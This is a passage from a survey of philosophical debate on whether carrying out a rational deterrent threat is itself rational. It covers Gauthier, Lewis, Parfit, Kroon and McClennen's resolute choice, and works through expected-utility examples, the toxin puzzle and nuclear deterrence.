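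Finkelstein thinks the line falls elsewhere, between sure gains and risky ones. To show this, she makes an assurance risky. Clarence's field is now twice the size of Doreen's, so Doreen offers him only a 50% chance of her help in exchange for his certain help next week. He accepts, flips a coin and loses. He now has to plough her field after receiving no help, yet he got the even chance he bargained for. Finkelstein changes the toxin case in the same way. The billionaire offers only one chance in a hundred of the million dollars, the toxin causes only a few hours' headache, and the drinker learns at midnight that she has lost. Finkelstein thinks that if the original drinker should drink, although drinking could no longer affect whether she got the money, the unlucky one should drink too.

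This is a good argument for treating assurances and threats alike, but it does not show that carrying out either is rational. Finkelstein assumes Gauthier's account of assurances, and she points out that somebody who finds it absurd for the unlucky drinker to drink may decide that the lucky one shouldn't either.

### Does the calculation need a guarantee?

In *Optimal Deterrence*, the game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculus makes sense only if prior commitments guarantee that the retaliator will carry out her threats. Without such commitments, they argued, her threats are not credible, and "empty threats invite attack".

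Gauthier can fairly answer that the calculation doesn't require a guarantee that the defender will retaliate. Suppose that her resolve would survive an attack only 80% of the time, so her threat deters only 40 of the 50 who fear retaliation. She is attacked 20 times in 100 and retaliates in four-fifths of those cases, so her expected utility is 0.2 × −108, or −21.6. This is worse than −11 but far better than −60. The calculation does require that her resolve actually makes her more likely to retaliate and that attackers can tell.

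In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin points out that a good argument may be enough to move one person to carry out a commitment, while another needs side bets or institutions to hold her to it. Gauthier's defender is meant to be someone the argument moves.

But she has to be moved by a good argument, and Finkelstein doubts that the 1984 calculation contains one. It compares prospects as they stand before the attack, which is right for somebody setting up a machine, who decides once about the whole course of events. Finkelstein compares such a device to a pill that makes a person do something. Taking the pill may be rational, but that does not make the resulting act rational. A defender who has no device and decides again after the attack no longer has the prospects that made the threat attractive.

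Finkelstein replaces Gauthier's condition with a stricter one. She counts the loss from retaliating in full, because it is certain by the time the defender has to retaliate, and weighs it against the improved chance of peace that the threat provided. In the example, the threat raised that chance by 50 percentage points, and peace is worth 100 more than an attack, so the benefit is 50. The loss from retaliating is 10, so the defender should carry out the threat. If the loss were more than 50, the defender should not retaliate, and so should not have made a sincere threat either. Gauthier's condition would have allowed losses of up to 500. Finkelstein accepts that her condition vindicates only a small number of threats, and it excludes the kind that worried Kavka, where retaliation is as bad as the attack or worse.

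The argument depends on counting a chance of a benefit as a benefit, even when the benefit never comes. Finkelstein compares such a chance to a gift of a lottery ticket, which a person might be glad to have whether or not it wins. She also cites American courts that have awarded compensation to patients who lost a chance of recovery because of negligence.

The example of the hundred attackers shows a weakness in the analogy. After the attack, the defender knows that she was facing one of the ten who attack regardless, and that no threat of hers would have stopped him. Her improved chance of peace reflected only her ignorance of whom she was facing, as if she had been given a ticket already printed as a loser. Clarence, by contrast, could have won his coin toss. Even where the chance was real, someone who holds the act-by-act view will answer that a past chance is no more a reason to lose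 something now than past money is.

### Choosing the disposition again

The philosopher Mark Vorobej accepted for argument's sake that acts are rational when they flow from the best disposition, and used this rule to argue against Gauthier. As MacIntosh explains his reasoning, the defender's best disposition is to retaliate before the attack but not to retaliate after it. If she is to act on the best disposition, she should therefore change to the new one once attacked and not retaliate. Since she can foresee this, she can't rationally intend to retaliate beforehand.

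Gauthier argues that the defender already took the possibility of failure into account when she chose her disposition, so recalculating after the attack counts it twice. Dworkin similarly observes that a strategy's failure alone can't show that adopting it was a mistake, "for there was always the possibility of failure." MacIntosh replies that the two calculations are different. When the defender chose her disposition, it might have led to peace or to retaliation, but now it can lead only to retaliation. She can agree that she made no mistake and still ask whether to retaliate now.

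Gauthier's remaining reply is that the best kind of agent to be is one who does not choose her disposition again, because nobody would fear any other kind. MacIntosh repeats his objection, arguing that after an attack the best kind of agent to be is one who does choose again. The same objection applies however many times the argument is repeated, because what was best before the attack is not what is best after it. The two sides disagree about which of these moments should determine whether retaliation is rational.

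It is also unclear what a disposition would have to be. In 1989, MacIntosh found two possibilities in Gauthier's book. A disposition might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion, that makes the agent act regardless of what she prefers at the time. Or it might be a new preference, strong enough that she now most wants to cooperate. If it is a mechanism, the agent does not act freely and rationally, though Gauthier says she does. If it is a preference, she is doing what she most wants and is not constrained. Gauthier seems to exclude the second possibility when he writes that constrained maximization "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

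Either possibility would take the defender out of the paradoxical case. A mechanism inside her would leave her nothing to decide, as a machine that retaliates automatically would. A new preference would make her one of Zagare's defenders who would rather fight. MacIntosh prefers the second possibility. He argues that it is rational for a person to change her preferences when having different ones would best serve those she already has. So the defender should come to want retaliation, which would then be rational on the ordinary view.

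Gauthier needs an intermediate kind of resolve, one that leaves the defender's ends unchanged and leaves her free to back down, yet gives her a reason not to. People often describe keeping a promise this way. They would rather not and could get out of it, but they keep it because they said they would. An economist will say that such people have a preference for keeping their word. If that description is always right, the resolve Gauthier needs does not exist.

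### What a threat can justify

Dworkin accepts Gauthier's inference for morality but rejects it for rationality, where he agrees with Kavka and Lewis. He argues that a defender who carries out a threat that was rational to make might not be irrational herself, but her act is irrational because she has reason not to do it and no independent reason to do it.

Gauthier thinks that moral justification can pass from the threat to the act. For example, if a drunk driver has injured nobody, the state may not simply take his money to pay the medical bills of strangers hurt in other accidents. But it may announce beforehand that anyone caught driving drunk will pay into a fund for accident victims, and then collect. The driver had no right to drive drunk, had been told of the fine, and could have avoided it. Gauthier thinks that if the announcement is legitimate, collecting the fine needs no further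 moral justification.

Dworkin can treat the two cases differently because being entitled to do something does not give someone a reason to do it. A legitimate threat may remove the moral objection to retaliating, but retaliating would still be worth nothing to the defender, which was the objection on the act-by-act view.

For nuclear weapons, his inference leads to the opposite of Gauthier's conclusion. An aggressor can be threatened in self-defence, within limits, but civilians cannot, so bombing them is wrong because threatening them was wrong. To show what is wrong with the threat, Dworkin imagines a shield that sends half of all incoming missiles back to their launch sites. If the enemy launches from cities, its civilians are in as much danger as they would be under ordinary deterrence. But if it moves its missiles into the desert, the shield still works. A government that relies on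 threatening cities has to keep civilians in danger, and find new ways to reach them if the enemy disperses them or builds defences.

Finkelstein worries that the inference justifies too much. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander had argued that any threat is legitimate if it serves to discourage a wrongful act and the wrongdoer has had notice of it. He reasoned that anyone who may make a threat may build a machine to carry it out, and that anyone who may build the machine may carry out the threat by hand. Alexander saw that this would permit a town to protect its courthouse lawn with an automatic machine gun if it put up enough notices, and he accepted the result. Finkelstein objects to the step from building the machine to acting by hand, for the same reason she rejects Gauthier's calculation. A justification for setting up the machine covers one decision made in advance, and shooting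 by hand is a separate decision that needs its own justification. She thinks carrying out a threat is justified only when it is part of a plan that is morally better as a whole than having no plan.

Gauthier's condition for a rational threat has no moral test of this kind, so his theory makes a blackmailer's threat credible as well as a defender's. Finkelstein gives an example of a plainly wrong threat. Abigail wants a job and threatens to tell Burt's wife about his affair if he applies for it. The affair is with Abigail herself, so telling would hurt her too. Suppose that keeping Burt away is worth 50 to her, that telling would leave her 10 worse off, and that there is a 90% chance he will give in. The threat is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 44, so on Gauthier's view she should make it and, if Burt applies anyway, tell his wife.

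Gauthier could reply that he was describing rational threats, not decent ones. But Burt can use Gauthier's reasoning too. If it is rational to adopt whatever disposition serves one best, Burt may do well to become someone who never gives in to blackmail. If Abigail can tell that he has, her threat is worth −10 and she has no reason to make it.

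## Lewis and Parfit: a rational threat, an irrational retaliation (1984 to 2001)

Gauthier's case for retaliation, unlike his case for the threat, depends on the claim that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. Lewis rejected that claim in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), where he wrote that he admired Gauthier's paper and disagreed with only one small but vital part of it. Parfit also rejected the claim and defended his position at greater length.

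### Two acts, two verdicts

It seems incredible that someone could be right to form an intention and wrong to carry it out. Kenny avoided this conclusion by condemning the intention, and Gauthier avoided it by defending the retaliation. Lewis accepted it, as Kavka had. But Kavka also thought that a fully rational agent could not form the intention, because she would see that acting on it was irrational. Lewis judged the intention and the act separately, and refused to infer a verdict on either from a verdict on the other.

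In the example of the hundred attackers, the defender should make the threat but should not carry it out if an attack comes anyway. Lewis thinks these two judgments fully answer what the defender should do.

Gauthier argued that this position is inconsistent. To call an act irrational, he said, is to say that the agent should not perform it, so someone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot reject the acts it requires. Lewis accepted this meaning of "irrational" but replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so one can be rational and the other irrational. He found it sad that forming the intention, which the agent should do, might cause her to retaliate, which she should not do.

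Lewis quoted from a draft that Gauthier had read at a conference in Maryland, and he warned that some of the quotations are missing from the final version. But Gauthier repeated the charge of inconsistency in *Afterthoughts*, a short piece in the same 1984 volume, and Parfit later quoted it from there.

Lewis's reply refutes the charge of inconsistency, but a consistent view can still be wrong. Gauthier could try to show that the defender's earlier decision gives her a reason to retaliate when she chooses again after the attack, but he would need a separate argument for that.

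### Running the inference backwards

Vorobej's *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986) accepts Gauthier's link between intention and act but uses it against him. Vorobej argues that if the best disposition changes once the attack has come, retaliating is irrational by Gauthier's own rule, and so the intention to retaliate must be irrational too. Vorobej and Lewis agree that the defender should not retaliate, but Lewis holds that she can still rationally intend to.

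MacIntosh adds that Gauthier's rule then gives conflicting results. It requires the defender to retaliate if applied before the attack and to refrain if applied just after it, unless Gauthier stipulates that only the first choice of disposition counts. MacIntosh finds no principled reason for this stipulation, since the later disposition is closer to the act.

Lewis's position avoids this trouble because it contains no rule by which an intention passes its rationality on to an act.

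### A desire implanted on purpose

In a footnote, Lewis gave Gauthier a better argument than the one Lewis was answering. Forming an intention takes more than saying "I shall". Lewis took an intention to be some compound of belief and desire about one's own future acts. To implant an intention to retaliate, the defender would therefore have to implant a desire that would move her to retaliate. Retaliating would then fulfil one of her desires, and so would be a rational means to one of her ends after all. The argument concerns only rationality, since an implanted desire to kill civilians would not make killing them right.

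Lewis replied that if the new desire does not cohere with her other desires, retaliating is rational only in the minimal sense that it fulfils one of her desires, though it does not serve her desires as a whole.

Lewis's reply is less clear than it looks. Suppose the defender gives herself a desire for revenge worth 15 points. Counting everything she now wants, retaliating leaves her at −95 and refraining at −100, so the new desire outweighs her old reasons. Lewis must therefore mean something more than adding up desires, perhaps that nothing else she wants supports the new one. But a taste for oysters has no such support either, and ordering them is not irrational. He would need an account of coherence that distinguishes the two desires, and he does not give one in the footnote.

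MacIntosh thinks the deterrer can avoid the objection by changing her preferences as a whole. She comes to prefer that harm be as small as possible unless someone attacks her, and in that case to prefer retaliation to everything else. No older preference then conflicts with the new one, and after an attack she has no reason to change back, because she no longer wants to minimise harm in all circumstances. To show how far the change goes, MacIntosh imagines a stranger who will not let her retaliate but will do it for her if she becomes a pacifist. She would then have reason to become one, as a means to revenge.

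Giving up an end can be a way to serve it, odd as that may seem. MacIntosh's example is a benefactor who will give you something you badly want only if you come to want very much not to have it. By changing what you want, you can get the thing, though you will not enjoy owning it. People similarly make wills to bring about things they will never see.

A defender with these new preferences is no longer in a paradoxical case, but MacIntosh thinks the dispute was really about which preferences it is rational to have.

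### Benefactor and fiend

Lewis worried that his answer to Gauthier was too quick, because the same person performs both of the acts being judged. He supposed for the sake of argument that American nuclear deterrence was a paradoxical case, and asked what to think of the officers in the missile fields. They were great benefactors, because they had formed the intention that best protected their country, but they were also ready to commit massacres that would achieve nothing except vengeance.

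Lewis answered that such a person is a strange mixture of good and evil, and that only a believer in a last judgment needs a single verdict on him, because the whole person must go to heaven or to hell. Lewis was content to leave that problem to God. If a good man had deliberately corrupted himself, as Kavka imagined, the answer would be even simpler, since he would have been good first and evil afterwards.

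Lewis did not condemn all vengefulness. He doubted that anyone could love a country without being at all disposed to harm its enemies. But he thought most of the people an American strike would kill were victims of the Soviet government, powerless subjects who obeyed it out of fear, so vengeance on them would be misdirected.

### Why Lewis called the paradox bogus

In the second half of the paper, Lewis argued that none of this applied to real nuclear deterrence. The title comes from a puzzle for Christians in which the Devil offers to save seven other souls in return for yours. If you accept, you seem to be both a hero beyond compare and a damned soul. Lewis thought a Christian should reject the story, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation. He called the case "completely bogus", and said the same of paradoxical nuclear deterrence.

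Lewis found it preposterous that anyone could know that vengeance was the only reason left to retaliate. After a large attack, an American president would know that many bombs had exploded and roughly where some of them had. He would not know how much of the country would survive the fallout and the disorder, or how many missiles the enemy still had. A counterattack might be useless, or it might destroy those missiles, stop the war or keep the enemy from ruling the postwar world. Lewis thought that launching one might well be right, as far as any choice could be in such a predicament.

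The right intention is therefore to counterattack only if it would be right, and only on a scale that would be right. Lewis thought this was ample for deterrence. Even a strike aimed solely at unfired missiles would destroy much else, and the enemy could not be sure that the Americans would stop there. So nobody needed to intend useless retaliation, and there is no paradox, because it was wrong both to form that intention and to carry it out.

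Kenny and Kavka objected that useless vengeance must still be the implicit threat against an all-out attack. Lewis answered that nobody under attack could tell that the attack was all-out. He knew that American war plans included "massive attack options", but warned against inferring intentions from plans, because planners prepare more options than anyone means to use and the existence of the plans is enough to frighten the enemy.

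Lewis's argument from ignorance is not enough to rule out the paradox. Suppose that retaliating would add 10 to the defender's losses but has some chance of reducing them by 50. It is worth doing only if that chance is better than one in five. Lewis shows that a president could never know the chance to be zero. But if the president's best estimate were one in ten, retaliation would still be a bad gamble, and a threat to retaliate anyway could still be worth making. To rule out the paradox, Lewis also needs his claim that the threat of useful retaliation deters well enough, which rests on his judgment that the Soviet leaders were cautious and easy to deter.

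Kroon disputes the history and thinks that real deterrers did hold the policy of massive retaliation, at least as a last resort within a more flexible policy. Lewis was uneasy at finding himself close to strategists who wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war, since he too said that only useful retaliation was acceptable. He saw the difference as one of scepticism, because they were confident in their scenarios for success and wanted weapons suited to them, whereas he thought that no scenario, hopeful or hopeless, deserved much trust.

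### The man who took the drug

Lewis's opposite verdicts seem obvious in an example that Parfit (1984) gave in *Reasons and Persons* and later called Schelling's Case. An armed man breaks into a house and threatens to start shooting the owner's children in five minutes unless the owner opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. Giving the man the gold is dangerous because he may then kill the whole family to get rid of witnesses, but ignoring him is also dangerous because he may shoot one child to show that he is serious.

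The owner has read *The Strategy of Conflict* and has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it and is soon reeling about the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he complains of the agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, and he is unlikely to note the number of the getaway car, so the robber's best course is to flee.

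On any plausible theory, it was rational for the man to take the drug, and it would be irrational for him to take an antidote while the robber is still there. Yet he acts very irrationally while drugged. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and uses the case to argue against the general claim that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, then acting on it cannot be irrational.

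Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behaviour helps him by convincing the robber that threats are useless, which would make the acts rational on any view. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, finished in 1994 and published in 2001, Parfit changes the story to answer this objection. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man does not need to prove that he is mad. Before the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do only harm, but they result from a state that benefits him, and Gauthier's view implies that they are rational as long as the harm does not outweigh that benefit.

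Gauthier accepted that the acts were rational. Parfit thought this very hard to believe. Even Hume, who put few limits on what a rational person could want, required people to be at least trying to achieve their aims. On Gauthier's view, a man could act rationally while trying to frustrate his own aims. Gauthier said that "rationality" was a technical term in the discussion, so intuitions about the word were no objection. Parfit replied that he was asking about rationality in the ordinary sense. Gauthier had also claimed to show that ordinary ideas about rationality were sometimes mistaken, and a stipulated meaning could not show that.

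Unlike the defender, the drugged man has lost the power to deliberate. Gauthier could limit his claim to dispositions that leave a person able to reason, so that it covers the defender but not the drugged man. Another of Parfit's examples in *Reasons and Persons*, Kate, keeps that power. She is a writer who believes that only happiness is good for her. Her strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and it makes her work until she is exhausted and depressed. Without that desire she would find her work boring and be less happy overall. She could stop on any given evening, and she believes that it is irrational not to. She concludes that her overwork is irrational but that she is not, because she could avoid it only by changing her desires in a way that would be worse for her.

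Kate is sane and acts freely, as the defender would. But her example will persuade fewer people than the robbery, because she cares about her books, and many would say that this gives her a good reason to go on working. Retaliation would serve nothing comparable that the defender cares about.

Parfit argues that if the defender could not help retaliating because her resolve was too strong, this may excuse her, but it does not show that retaliating was rational. Similarly, the drugged man's condition does not make it rational for him to burn his manuscripts.

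### An unwelcome side effect

Gauthier replied, without appealing to madness, that an act cannot be irrational if it is necessary to a rational policy. Parfit answered that the act is not necessary to the policy, since there is no retaliation if deterrence succeeds. Even where the act will certainly follow, as when someone becomes trustworthy and then has to keep a promise to her own disadvantage, the benefit comes from the disposition, and the act is an unwelcome side effect. If the policy's success did depend on the act, the act could not be bad for the agent while the policy was good for her.

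The defender's figures illustrate his point. The sincere threat is worth −11, of which −10 comes from attacks that no threat would have prevented and −1 from the one-in-ten chance that she will lose a further 10 by retaliating. The threat deters fifty attackers in a hundred because they can tell that she intends to retaliate, and her actually retaliating adds only the −1.

Gauthier would say that she cannot have the −10 alone, because attackers would detect an intention she was not going to act on. Parfit can agree, but he distinguishes two meanings of the claim that the act "should" occur. The value of the policy implies that things should be such that the act occurs, but not that the agent has good reason to perform it. If only one medicine will cure a patient, she should take it even though it will make her sick, but she does not have to regard the sickness as a good thing.

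This answers the charge of inconsistency more fully than Lewis did, because it explains how someone can endorse a policy and reject an act that follows from it. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because sickness happens to the patient, whereas the defender has to decide to retaliate. That difference seems to favour Parfit, because if retaliation is a side effect that she can still prevent, she has every reason to prevent it.

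### Useful beliefs and true ones

Perhaps the defender cannot resolve to retaliate unless she believes that retaliating would be rational. It would then be in her interest to believe Gauthier's theory. Parfit doubts that the belief is always needed, because the man with the drug manages without it. He also wonders how anyone could acquire it, since it is hard to believe something just because the belief would be useful. He had suggested earlier that a person might need a hypnotist, who would also have to make her forget the visit. But he grants for the sake of argument that the defender needs the belief and can acquire it, and asks whether this would show the belief to be true.

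Gauthier's first version of the argument started from the ordinary theory, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. Believing Gauthier's theory would be best for the agent, so on the ordinary theory it is rational to change one's mind and believe it. He concluded that his theory was the true one. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out in a letter to Parfit that this argument gives Gauthier's theory no support. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because they contradict each other. If the ordinary theory is false, it does not matter which beliefs are rational according to it.

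Parfit had made much the same objection in 1984 to an argument about keeping promises, and he knew people it did not convince. They thought a false theory's recommendation might still matter. He asked them to suppose that some false theory of rationality told people to make themselves believe that the Earth is flat.

On a more charitable reading, Gauthier argues that the ordinary theory undermines itself because people who accept it have reason to stop accepting it. Parfit calls such a theory self-effacing and denies that this is a defect. If people do better by believing something else, then they achieve the theory's aim by changing their belief. The true theory of rationality may not be the best one to believe.

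Gauthier later argued for his view directly, without starting from the ordinary theory. Parfit replied that Gauthier would still need the premise that a belief about rationality is true if it is in our interest to hold it. But Gauthier rejected that premise. He had imagined a demon who rewards people for beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the rewarded beliefs could be false. Parfit adds that the demon might reward the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. A reward gives someone a practical reason to acquire a belief, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

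### Can it be a curse to be rational?

Gauthier's best argument is that, on the act-by-act view, rational defenders do worse than those who are irrational enough to mean their threats. He thought a theory that makes rationality a handicap must have misdescribed it.

Parfit begins his answer with Gauthier's concession that, even on Gauthier's own view, people would do better to reason badly if a demon rewarded bad reasoning. Gauthier thought that no theory could avoid this. Parfit points out that a theory easily could, by defining good reasoning as whatever reasoning is in our interest. Nobody would accept that definition, because crazy reasoning is still crazy when it benefits us. So the mere fact that a theory never makes rationality a curse does not support it, and the fact that irrational conduct can also benefit us is no objection to the act-by-act view.

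Gauthier could deny that the two cases are parallel. The aim of reasoning about what is true is to reach the truth, and someone who loses money by believing the truth has still reached it. The aim of reasoning about what to do is to achieve the agent's ends, so a way of choosing that predictably achieves them less well has failed. Examples involving demons do not fully answer this argument.

The robbery case gives a better answer. The man who takes the drug is not worse off for being rational, because his rationality leads him to take it. The act-by-act view implies that the defender, too, should make herself someone who will retaliate, if she can. The view is a handicap only when she cannot, and then she loses because other people can foresee what she will do, not because she chose something worse than another option open to her at the time. Gauthier thinks that a firm resolution is itself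 a way to bind oneself to retaliate, and one available to everyone. Parfit does not dispute that resolving sometimes works, but he denies that this would make the resulting acts rational.

Schelling's Case also makes Gauthier's view harder to state. The drug is worth taking only for a few minutes, so he has to say that acts are rational when they flow from a state that is useful at the time. But a sincere threat stops being useful once the attack has come. Parfit raises the same problem with a second story, about a bomb and a coconut, which led Gauthier to revise his theory.

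### How a rational deterrer might come to retaliate

Lewis and Parfit leave open how a clear-headed defender could form such an intention without a drug. Kroon takes up this question in his 1996 article. Like them, he accepts that the threat can be rational and the retaliation irrational, but he denies Kavka's further claim that only a defective agent could make the threat sincerely.

One argument for Kavka's claim is that rational people are disposed to act rationally, while someone who intends to retaliate is disposed to act irrationally. Kroon replies that a disposition need not hold in every possible circumstance. A glass is fragile even if it would not break under some strange conditions, and a person can be rational now even if Alzheimer's disease would make her irrational. He also imagines a woman, Smith, who would become psychotic if others did a certain thing to her. Her enemies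 fear the consequences and leave her alone, so she sensibly declines treatment that would remove this tendency.

Unlike Smith, who does not intend her psychotic behaviour, the deterrer intends to retaliate. Kroon uses anger to explain how she can. She imagines the attack happening despite everything she has done to show how much she cares about preventing it. This makes her angry, and in her anger she finds it easy to choose revenge, though she knows it would be irrational. The choice comes from her own commitments and an ordinary human emotion, so she doesn't have to corrupt herself or adopt a new goal. She then makes sure that she has the weapons and that no slow procedure would keep her from using them. Her opponents can see all this, and they know that people in her position do not always stay calm.

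Kroon admits that imagined anger may be a poor guide to what the deterrer would do, since people who watch violent films often imagine themselves doing things they would never do. He thinks this was always a weakness in the American promise to retaliate for an attack on Western Europe, because anger on behalf of an ally is less reliable than anger at the destruction of one's own country.

If the attack comes, a deterrer who remains fully rational will not retaliate. But she may not remain fully rational, and then she will carry out her threat. Kroon calls such a person rationally unlucky, because a twin who made the same threat for the same reasons but was never attacked would count as fully rational, while she does not. He compares this with moral luck, the idea that how we should judge people can depend on events they don't control.

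This is hard to reconcile with his own account, on which being rational is a matter of what a person is disposed to do, because the twins have the same dispositions. Kroon can treat them differently only by counting an attack as one of the strange circumstances that do not matter, like the onset of Alzheimer's disease. But an attack is exactly what each twin has planned for. Lewis's description seems more accurate, since it applies to both women. Each made a rational threat and was prepared to do something irrational. When Kroon counted Lewis among those who think a sincere deterrer must be partly irrational, Lewis told him that this was clearly so only if the standard for full rationality was very high.

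Kroon says that even if this vengeful state is not an intention, it would still amount to a serious threat. It would differ from Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance because the deterrer has planned it. Its effect depends on how likely she is to lose control and retaliate, and on how much risk the attackers will accept. As with Schelling's rocking boat, a chance of retaliation is slightly better for her than a certainty if it is enough to deter the fifty. But if the chance is one in five and the fifty are willing to run that risk, sixty in a hundred attack and she expects −61.2, which is worse than making no threat.

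## Resolute choice and the stability of plans (1987 to 2009)

Kroon's deterrer carries out her threat only if anger overcomes her, and Parfit's drugged man has stopped reasoning. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a calm, self-controlled person could rationally carry out a plan even when doing so left her worse off. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he argued that such a person adopts the best plan available and then follows it because she adopted it, even when she would depart from it if she were choosing afresh. He called this resolute choice.

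McClennen's subject was wider than threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as one in which each of a series of choices seems to serve someone's concerns well, but the series serves them badly. In *Connections* (1990), a later chapter of his book, McClennen offers resolute choice as the solution to one such problem, faced by people whose way of weighing prospects does not fit expected utility theory. The defender's way does fit the theory, so she was not the book's main concern, but McClennen soon applied resolute choice to promises, rules and threats.

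### Three ways to pass the Sirens

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, explains resolute choice with the story of Ulysses. The economist Robert Strotz had used the same story in a 1956 article on people whose preferences change over time. Ulysses wants to get home, but he expects that once he hears the Sirens he will want to stay. If he plans to sail past and takes no precautions, he is a myopic chooser, who ignores what he could predict about his own later choices. A sophisticated Ulysses considers only plans that he would carry out, so he has his men tie him to the mast. A resolute Ulysses plans to sail past the island and does so without being tied.

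McClennen sets aside the version of the story in which the song overpowers Ulysses, as an addictive drug might. His Ulysses can still think, but he gets into trouble because he asks at each moment what would be best from then on, regardless of what he had planned.

The standard view of such cases combines two assumptions. The first is that people should judge their options by how they rank the outcomes. This alone does not settle what Ulysses should do, because his ranking changes between setting out and hearing the song. The second is that only his ranking at the moment of choice matters, and only as it applies to outcomes he can still reach. McClennen keeps the first assumption and gives up the second, which he traces to a principle he calls separability.

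Separability requires an agent at any point in a plan to choose exactly what she would choose if the same remaining options, with the same outcomes, came to her as a new problem with no history. For the defender, the new problem is to choose between −100 and −110, having never made a threat. She would choose −100, so separability rules out retaliation. Backward induction depends on the same principle, because it settles the last choice in isolation before turning to the earlier ones. McClennen wrote in his book that under separability "the notion of a commitment to a plan has no meaning", a remark the philosopher Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*.

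McClennen thought decision theorists had taken separability for granted, and he found no good argument for it. One might argue that only present preferences can move a person to act, since a cause cannot work at a distance in time. But one of her present preferences may be to do what she planned. Others, such as the economist Peter Hammond, treated separability as a matter of consistency. McClennen asked why a choice made within a plan has to match a choice made without one. To those who found this intuitively obvious, he replied that forty years of debate had turned up many people with the opposite intuition. The remaining argument was that people who violate separability do worse for it, but he thought they do better.

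### What resolve saves

To see why, suppose the defender can buy a device that forces her to retaliate. Buying it lowers her payoff by 5 points whether or not an attack comes.

| | 40 never attack | 50 attack only if they expect no retaliation | 10 attack regardless | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0 | −100 | −100 | −60 |
| Sophisticated, no device | 0 | −100 | −100 | −60 |
| Sophisticated, with device | −5 | −5 | −115 | −16 |
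| Resolute | 0 | 0 | −110 | −11 |

The myopic defender means her threat when she makes it, but she will drop it when an attack comes. The fifty care about what she will do, and they attack if they can predict it. If they could detect only her present intention, she would get the best result, −10, because she would deter them and never suffer the losses from retaliating.

The sophisticated defender knows she would not retaliate, so a bare threat is useless to her. She buys the device if she can, since −16 is much better than −60. The resolute defender gets the same protection from her own resolve, without spending 5 points on the device.

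McClennen sees two further drawbacks to such devices. They take away the agent's freedom, and they leave her unable to adapt, as Ulysses would be if his crew mutinied while he was tied up. A resolute agent can adapt, because she sticks to her plan only if events turn out as she expected and may reconsider if she learns something new about the outcomes. A defender could therefore hold her fire if she discovered that an alarm was false. But a real attack would not release her, because she allowed for it when she made the plan.

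The figure of −11 holds only if all of the fifty recognise her resolve. McClennen first develops his argument for ideal conditions, in which each side can anticipate any conclusion the other reaches, and he admits that real people often lack this assurance. An attacker can inspect a device more easily than a state of mind. If only a share q of the fifty recognise the defender's resolve, the probability of attack is 0.6 − 0.5q. Because she always retaliates, her expected utility is −66 + 55q. This is better than the device's −16 only if q is more than ten-elevenths, or about 91%. If q is lower, she should buy the device.

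### Doing better and acting rationally

McClennen defends resolute choice on pragmatic grounds, arguing that people who choose this way do better. Decision theorists already use this kind of argument against myopia. Other people can lead a myopic chooser through a series of trades, each of which she accepts, that together leave her poorer. Sophisticated choosers avoid this, and theorists take that as a reason to be sophisticated. McClennen points out that resolute choosers do better than sophisticated ones, keeping more of their money, freedom and flexibility. He concludes that anyone who accepts the argument for sophistication should also accept the argument for resolve.

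He adds that only the sophisticated chooser's own disposition to reconsider keeps her from the better result, so she has a reason to change it. If rationality requires separability, then fully rational people do worse than people capable of "a special sort" of irrationality. Schelling had recommended that rational bargainers tie their own hands, but McClennen thought this advice was for people who were not fully rational.

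The usual reply is that doing better overall does not make the later act rational. Levy develops this reply for the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays someone for intending to drink a toxin, not for drinking it. He regards resolute planning as the best-known version of the view that drinking would be rational. Its supporters have to find something in the past that gives a reason to drink.

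Levy considers whether she owes it to herself to drink because she promised herself she would. He thinks the promise creates no moral obligation, since she made it to get rich and it concerns nobody else's welfare. At most it creates a practical obligation, whose point is to serve her own interests. But she now serves those interests better by not drinking, so the obligation gives way.

Gauthier compares whole courses of action instead. He considers only two, intending to drink and then drinking, or never intending to drink, because nobody can plan to form the intention and then abandon it. Levy accepts that the first course is better but denies that this makes drinking rational. Gauthier judges a course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. Levy argues that the act of drinking should be judged the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, and that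 drinking has the worse outcome.

McClennen could object that this appeal to parity amounts to separability, since it compares the act with its alternative as if no plan existed. Levy does not prove that this comparison is the right one. He says it is reasonable to presume so until someone shows otherwise. The burden of proof therefore remains in dispute, but the pragmatic argument does not meet it for McClennen either. That argument shows that resolute people fare better, which Parfit would also grant, but not that each thing they do is rational.

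The argument against myopia may have the same limit. *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008) holds that such arguments give only conditional advice. They show that someone who wants to choose piecemeal without suffering for it had better satisfy certain constraints, but not that the constraints are rational in themselves. If so, McClennen is right that the arguments for sophistication and for resolve are parallel, but both establish less than he hoped.

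McClennen also had an answer to MacIntosh's question whether a constrained agent acts against her own preferences. In a note to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), he says that a resolute agent always does what she prefers at the time. She prefers the act that her plan requires, although she would not prefer its outcome if she considered it apart from the plan. This preference differs from a taste for revenge or for keeping one's word because she has it because of the plan's benefits. But MacIntosh's objection about choosing again would apply to it too. In *Preference's Progress* (1991), MacIntosh adds that she cannot escape the objection by making her commitment irrevocable, because the principle that required her to adopt it would later require her to give it up, which she could not do.

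### The self who only loses

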